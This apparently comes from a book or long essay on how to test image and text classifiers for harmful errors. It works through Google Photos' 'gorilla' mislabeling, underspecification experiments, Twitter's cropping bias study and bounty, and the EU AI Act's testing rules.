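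A billion photos is only two per user for an app the size of Google Photos in 2018. Under the invented costs used earlier to assess Google's block, the company should lift the block only if the app calls a person a gorilla in fewer than one in 33 million photos of people. To show that, Google would need to test the app on about 100 million photos of people without a single such mistake.

Finding that many suitable photos is harder than running the software on them. If every photo shows a person and none shows an ape, every "gorilla" label is wrong, so nobody has to check the photos one by one. But pictures of sunsets and dinners don't count towards the total, and a thousand near-identical pictures of one person don't count as a thousand, because the rule assumes independent photos. The "Gorillas" album contained a series of pictures of the same two people, so this kind of error can come in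 clusters.

Testers need far fewer photos if they have a good idea of which kind will be mislabeled. Suppose the mistake happens in one in 1,000 photos of dark-skinned people with partly hidden faces in dim light, and never in other photos. If such photos make up one in 1,000 uploads, the overall error rate is one in a million. A tester who draws uploads at random needs about 3 million photos for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, while one who collects only the difficult kind needs about 3,000. But if the smaller test finds no mistakes, that is evidence only about the kind of photo the tester thought of.

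### Error rates for each group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting error rates separately for each group or condition instead of as a single average. Testers need to know which group each test example belongs to and have enough examples from every group.

The method works well for errors that are common within a group. *Gender Shades* used it to expose the gaps in face analysis software, and the companies named in the paper then reduced those gaps. Jigsaw would probably have caught the problems with comment filters too if it had compared scores across identity groups before launch. For image taggers, Katzman and colleagues describe a broader version that checks whether the software tags everyday objects equally well in photos of different groups. This can reveal a weakness even if the software never labels the people themselves.

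Accuracy estimates for a group are unreliable when it has few test images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the accuracy of a model for classifying skin conditions by skin type, with 2,619 test images for type III but only 109 for type V. If the accuracy were 70% for both, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for type III and 9 for type V. A difference of several points between them could be due to chance, and a real difference of that size could go unnoticed.

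Rare insults are even harder to detect. If an app mislabels one in 10,000 photos of Black people as animals, a test with 1,000 such photos has a 90% chance of missing the error. Disaggregated evaluation alone would have caught the "Gorillas" error only if the error was quite common or the test was very large. It would also have missed the fault in the care-management algorithm if the testers had compared the algorithm's predictions with spending.

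Collecting more photos of a group can itself do harm. In 2019, Google tried to improve face recognition on its Android phones by adding face scans of more people with dark skin to its data. The New York Times reports that contractors collecting the scans targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

### Searching for the worst mix-ups

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the classifier gave. Each cell shows the number of test photos with that pair of labels. Accuracy depends only on the diagonal, where the two labels agree. The other cells count the mistakes, so a reviewer who wants to prevent a scandal checks those, starting with the mistakes that would do the most harm.

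A table counting how often a classifier mistakes each label for another can miss serious errors when there are many labels. Google's 2013 photo search had 1,100 labels, so its table would have about 1.2 million cells for mistakes. A test of 10,000 photos can fill at most 10,000 of them, so more than 99% will be zero however bad the classifier is. A zero for people labeled "gorilla" is reassuring only if the test included a very large number of people.

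The team therefore has to list the worst pairs first and then collect photos for them. Katzman and colleagues call this an incidence-based approach. The list can also include labels that shouldn't appear on any photo and kinds of photo that shouldn't get any labels.

Testers can learn more by checking the classifier's scores as well as its final labels. They can sort photos of people by "gorilla" score and inspect the highest ones, even if "person" ranked first in every photo. A photo that scores 0.50 for "person" and 0.45 for "gorilla" is a clear warning even though it doesn't count as an error, and a few dozen of these would show which lighting or poses to test next.

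OpenAI's test of CLIP found animal and crime labels on photos of people, which is the best evidence that such a search works. A similar search would very likely have caught the Google Photos error if the photos had included enough dark-skinned people in poor light. If Yonatan Zunger's list of bugs he never wanted to see existed before the launch, Google had already thought of the mistake, which is the difficult part.

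Flickr's "jungle gym" tag on photos of concentration camps is harder to catch, because a team checking for insults to people would probably not have thought of it. A team can extend its list of bad combinations of labels and images by asking people from many backgrounds what would offend them, but it will still miss some.

### Changing one word or one feature

A template test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Jigsaw's researchers did this by swapping the identity words in their template sentences. The tester doesn't need to know the correct toxicity score, only that the harmless versions should all get roughly the same one. A computer can therefore run thousands of comparisons without anyone labeling the results.

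In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a well-known method of this kind for language software. D'Amour and colleagues cite it for failures where a typo or an apparently irrelevant word changes a model's answer. If Jigsaw had run its template sentences before the launch, it would have seen the high scores for "gay" without needing journalists to point them out.

The method is harder to apply to photos, because changing a person's skin tone can also change the contrast of the whole picture. Katzman and colleagues mention researchers who retook photos with wigs and other props, generated artificial faces with different features, or found pairs of similar photos, such as pictures of male and female CEOs. Such tests can help explain an error as well as find it. If a gap between groups disappears when testers remove the photos with hidden faces, the hidden faces probably caused it.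 Google could have used such tests to find out whether poor light, hidden faces or skin tone contributed most to its 2015 error.

A template test could also have exposed the asthma problem in the neural networks that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The researchers could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. But they would have needed to think of testing for asthma, and they could have missed a similar error for another condition.

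The obvious test of the care-management algorithm, changing a patient's race in the records, would have been falsely reassuring. The algorithm didn't use race, so its output would have stayed the same. A template test shows only whether the detail the tester changed affects the output directly.

### Models that tie on ordinary tests

D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models that rated how similar two sentences were and differed only in the random choices made during training. For each profession, they used templates to compare a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". They then measured how closely the difference between the two similarity scores followed the real share of women in each job. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, even though all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

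This is an example of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Suppose that β is 0.5 and D is 5, or that β is 0.4 and D is 10. The growth rate is 0.3 a day in both cases, so data from the first weeks can't tell them apart. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected in the first case and 40% in the second. A forecaster who checks only the early data has no basis for choosing between them.

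Image classifiers have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network, on ImageNet. Each copy started from different random numbers, and everything else was the same. They then gave the copies stress tests, which are tests on inputs that are deliberately difficult or different from the training data:

| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
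|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photos, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted how well it would do on damaged ones compared with the other copies. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger photo collection, was more accurate on every test, but its copies also differed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photos and 1.9 on photos with changed contrast.

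The researchers found similar differences in a system designed to detect eye disease in real clinics. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two copies had about equally reliable confidence scores for the four familiar cameras but behaved quite differently on the new one.

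A developer can therefore train several copies of a classifier and release the one that does best on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing this way need not reduce ordinary accuracy. For a photo app, testers could darken or blur pictures of people, or cover part of a face. For a gun detector, they could carry chip bags, phones and clarinets past a school's own cameras at different angles and times of day. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the Kenwood alert partly on the lighting, which testers can easily vary.

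Comparing copies of a model trained with different random numbers doesn't help when the training data supports the wrong rule. Every copy of the pneumonia model would have learned that asthma lowered the risk, because asthma was associated with lower risk in the hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues give another medical example, a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. A test that removed the ink would expose this.

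Stress tests have become common in research. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists uses in medical imaging, language software and clinical prediction, and mentions a newer method that compares the explanations for answers from different copies of a model. The experiments show that stress tests find differences that ordinary tests miss, but they don't measure whether companies that use them release fewer harmful products, which would be much harder to study.

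### Reviewing the labels and the target

Some errors are easier to find by reading the label set than by testing the classifier. A reviewer can check whether each label is offensive, whether a photo can show it, and whether any common kind of photo lacks a suitable label. At ten seconds each, reading ImageNet's 2,832 labels for people would have taken about eight hours and turned up "kleptomaniac" ten years before ImageNet Roulette did.

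The same kind of review would have caught the missing label for children in the CLIP experiment, but not the Google Photos error, because "gorilla" is an acceptable label for gorillas.

Reviewing the target means writing down what the makers want to know and comparing it with what the training labels record. For the care-management algorithm, that would have meant comparing "who is sick" with "who will cost the most". The difference is obvious once written down, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to measure how much it mattered. Their audit is also the best evidence for this practice, since a different target greatly changed which patients ranked highest.

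A review helps only if the reviewers are willing to act on it. Cost was the standard target across the industry, so many people must have known that the software predicted spending and thought it acceptable.

### Releasing the product in stages

Companies often give a new product to employees first, then to a small share of customers, and then to everyone. This can expose errors nobody anticipated, because users bring their own photos.

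A small trial can easily miss an error that affects only some users. Suppose an app mislabels one in 100,000 of the photos that Black users upload, and each employee in the trial has 5,000 photos. If five of 100 employees in the trial are Black, the expected number of errors is 0.25, and the chance of seeing none is 78%. With 1,000 employees, 50 of them Black, the expected number is 2.5 and the chance of seeing none falls to 8%. A company could get the same 8% by testing with only 50 Black volunteers. This fits the former employees' complaint about Google Photos, although nobody has published the real figures.

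A school system can test a gun detector silently by recording its alerts without sending them to principals or the police. Based on a count by the Kenwood students' lawyer, a month of this in Baltimore County would have produced about 360 false positives. The test would have shown the school system how much work false alerts would create, but not that armed police could still arrive after an alert was canceled, as they did that evening. To find that weakness, the schools would have had to rehearse a false alert with the people who would receive it.

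User reports help only if users can see the error and the company acts on what they say. The care-management patients couldn't see the error that affected them. Nest's customers noticed their cameras confusing people marked as familiar. One got alerts that his mother was at the door when it was his mother-in-law. According to The New York Times, a support representative advised customers with such problems to delete all their labels and start again. That may have helped some of them, but the engineers wouldn't have learned from it which faces the software confused.

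### Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter tested its photo-cropping software for bias before release but missed a difference that its own researchers later measured. The company began using the software in 2018 to crop photos for previews. Trained on recordings of people's eye movements, the software scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then cropped around the highest-scoring point.

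In September 2020, Twitter users posted pictures that contained a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person and complained that the preview showed only the light-skinned one. Others said that it sometimes focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter responded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had checked for bias before launch by putting two faces into one image and recording which scored higher. It had run 200 trials each for white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female faces. It had found no bias, but conceded that it should have published the method at the time.

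With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the software selected white faces 54% of the time, a test of this size would have had only about a 20% chance of producing a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, Twitter would have needed about 1,200 trials. The extra trials would have taken little effort, since a computer did the work.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test for the company. They took photos of celebrities, joined two at random and checked which person got the highest score. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to 1 point. These are the results, partly from the company's summary, Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021):

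| People in the picture | Group the software favored | How often |
|---|---|---|
| a woman and a man | women | 58% |
| a white and a Black person | white people | 54% |
| a white and a Black woman | white women | 57% |
| a white and a Black man | white men | 52% |
| a white woman and a Black man | white women | 63.5% |

The users were right that the software favored white people, but the difference was smaller than their examples suggested. The results are also less precise than the 1-point margin implies, because only 213 of the photos showed white women, and drawing the same photos repeatedly doesn't show how the software treats others.

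The cause is uncertain. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, and lighter skin may stand out more against those. An earlier test by a Twitter user, which used 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background and found a preference for Black people, fits this explanation. Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative and add that it wouldn't excuse the difference.

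The results gave less support to the complaint about women's bodies. In 100 photos of women and 100 of men, the crop missed the head in no more than three photos per group, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues also point out that the software turns a slight preference into an absolute one. If two people in a photo score 0.51 and 0.49, the preview shows the person with the higher score every time, whoever posts the picture. The company could have varied the crop or let users choose it. The researchers recommended dropping this kind of cropping, partly because even a balanced crop can change the meaning of a picture in ways its owner didn't intend. Twitter agreed that how to crop a photo is "a decision best made by people". In May 2021, after a trial that began in March, it started showing photos of standard shapes in full on its phone apps.

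#### The bias bounty

Yee told Tech Brew that the study was "pretty limited in scope", with race simplified to Black and white (*Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping*, 2021). To find other problems, Twitter released the software and offered prizes to outsiders who could show that it did harm, much as companies have long paid bounties for security flaws. The contest ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021.

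The winner of Twitter's bias bounty challenge altered faces one feature at a time and found that the software preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Another entrant found that the software rarely chose people with white hair. Others found that it preferred English to Arabic script and emojis with lighter skin, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The company's own tests had covered only race and gender, so entrants found several problems that Twitter had apparently not looked for. Some successful entrants weren't experts in machine learning.

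AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* welcomed the experiment but noted that the five winners shared only $7,000. It also objected that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, rather than the one that determined which posts people saw. Both criticisms seem fair. The contest also came three years after the feature's release, when Twitter had already begun to withdraw it, but a company could offer a similar bounty on a test version before release.

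Twitter published the details of its tests only after users complained. OpenAI published its tests of CLIP, while Google has released no comparable figures for the "Gorillas" error, nor has Omnilert for its gun detector. These companies are too few to show how common publication is across the industry, but they show that developers have largely decided for themselves whether to publish.

### What the law requires

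The European Union's AI Act sets testing duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

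None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. That July, the European Union passed an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some kinds of biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most systems put on the market before these dates will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

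An ordinary photo labeler probably won't fall under the rules even then. The three biometric uses on the list are identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognizing their emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that software which only recognizes objects doesn't use biometric data. An app that sorts pictures into "beach", "dog" and "gorilla" therefore seems to fall outside the biometric category, even if it sometimes gives those labels to people. The category could include an app that deliberately tagged people by race or religion from their faces.

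The draft guidelines would also leave out some of the other software that failed. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that assigning a gender to someone from facial features is not high-risk under the guidelines, because EU data protection law doesn't treat gender as sensitive. *Gender Shades* examined this task. The guidelines also don't count software that searches for weapons as remote identification if it doesn't use biometric data. A gun detector could still be high-risk under another heading, depending on who uses it and for what.

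The July amendment removed one obstacle to testing. To compare error rates by race, a developer needs to know the race of the people in the test data, and EU law restricts the use of such information. The EU AI Act's new Article 4a lets developers use it to find and correct serious biases, including in systems that aren't high-risk. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, and they must protect the racial data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The article doesn't require developers to look for bias, so the maker of a photo app can choose whether to run such a test.
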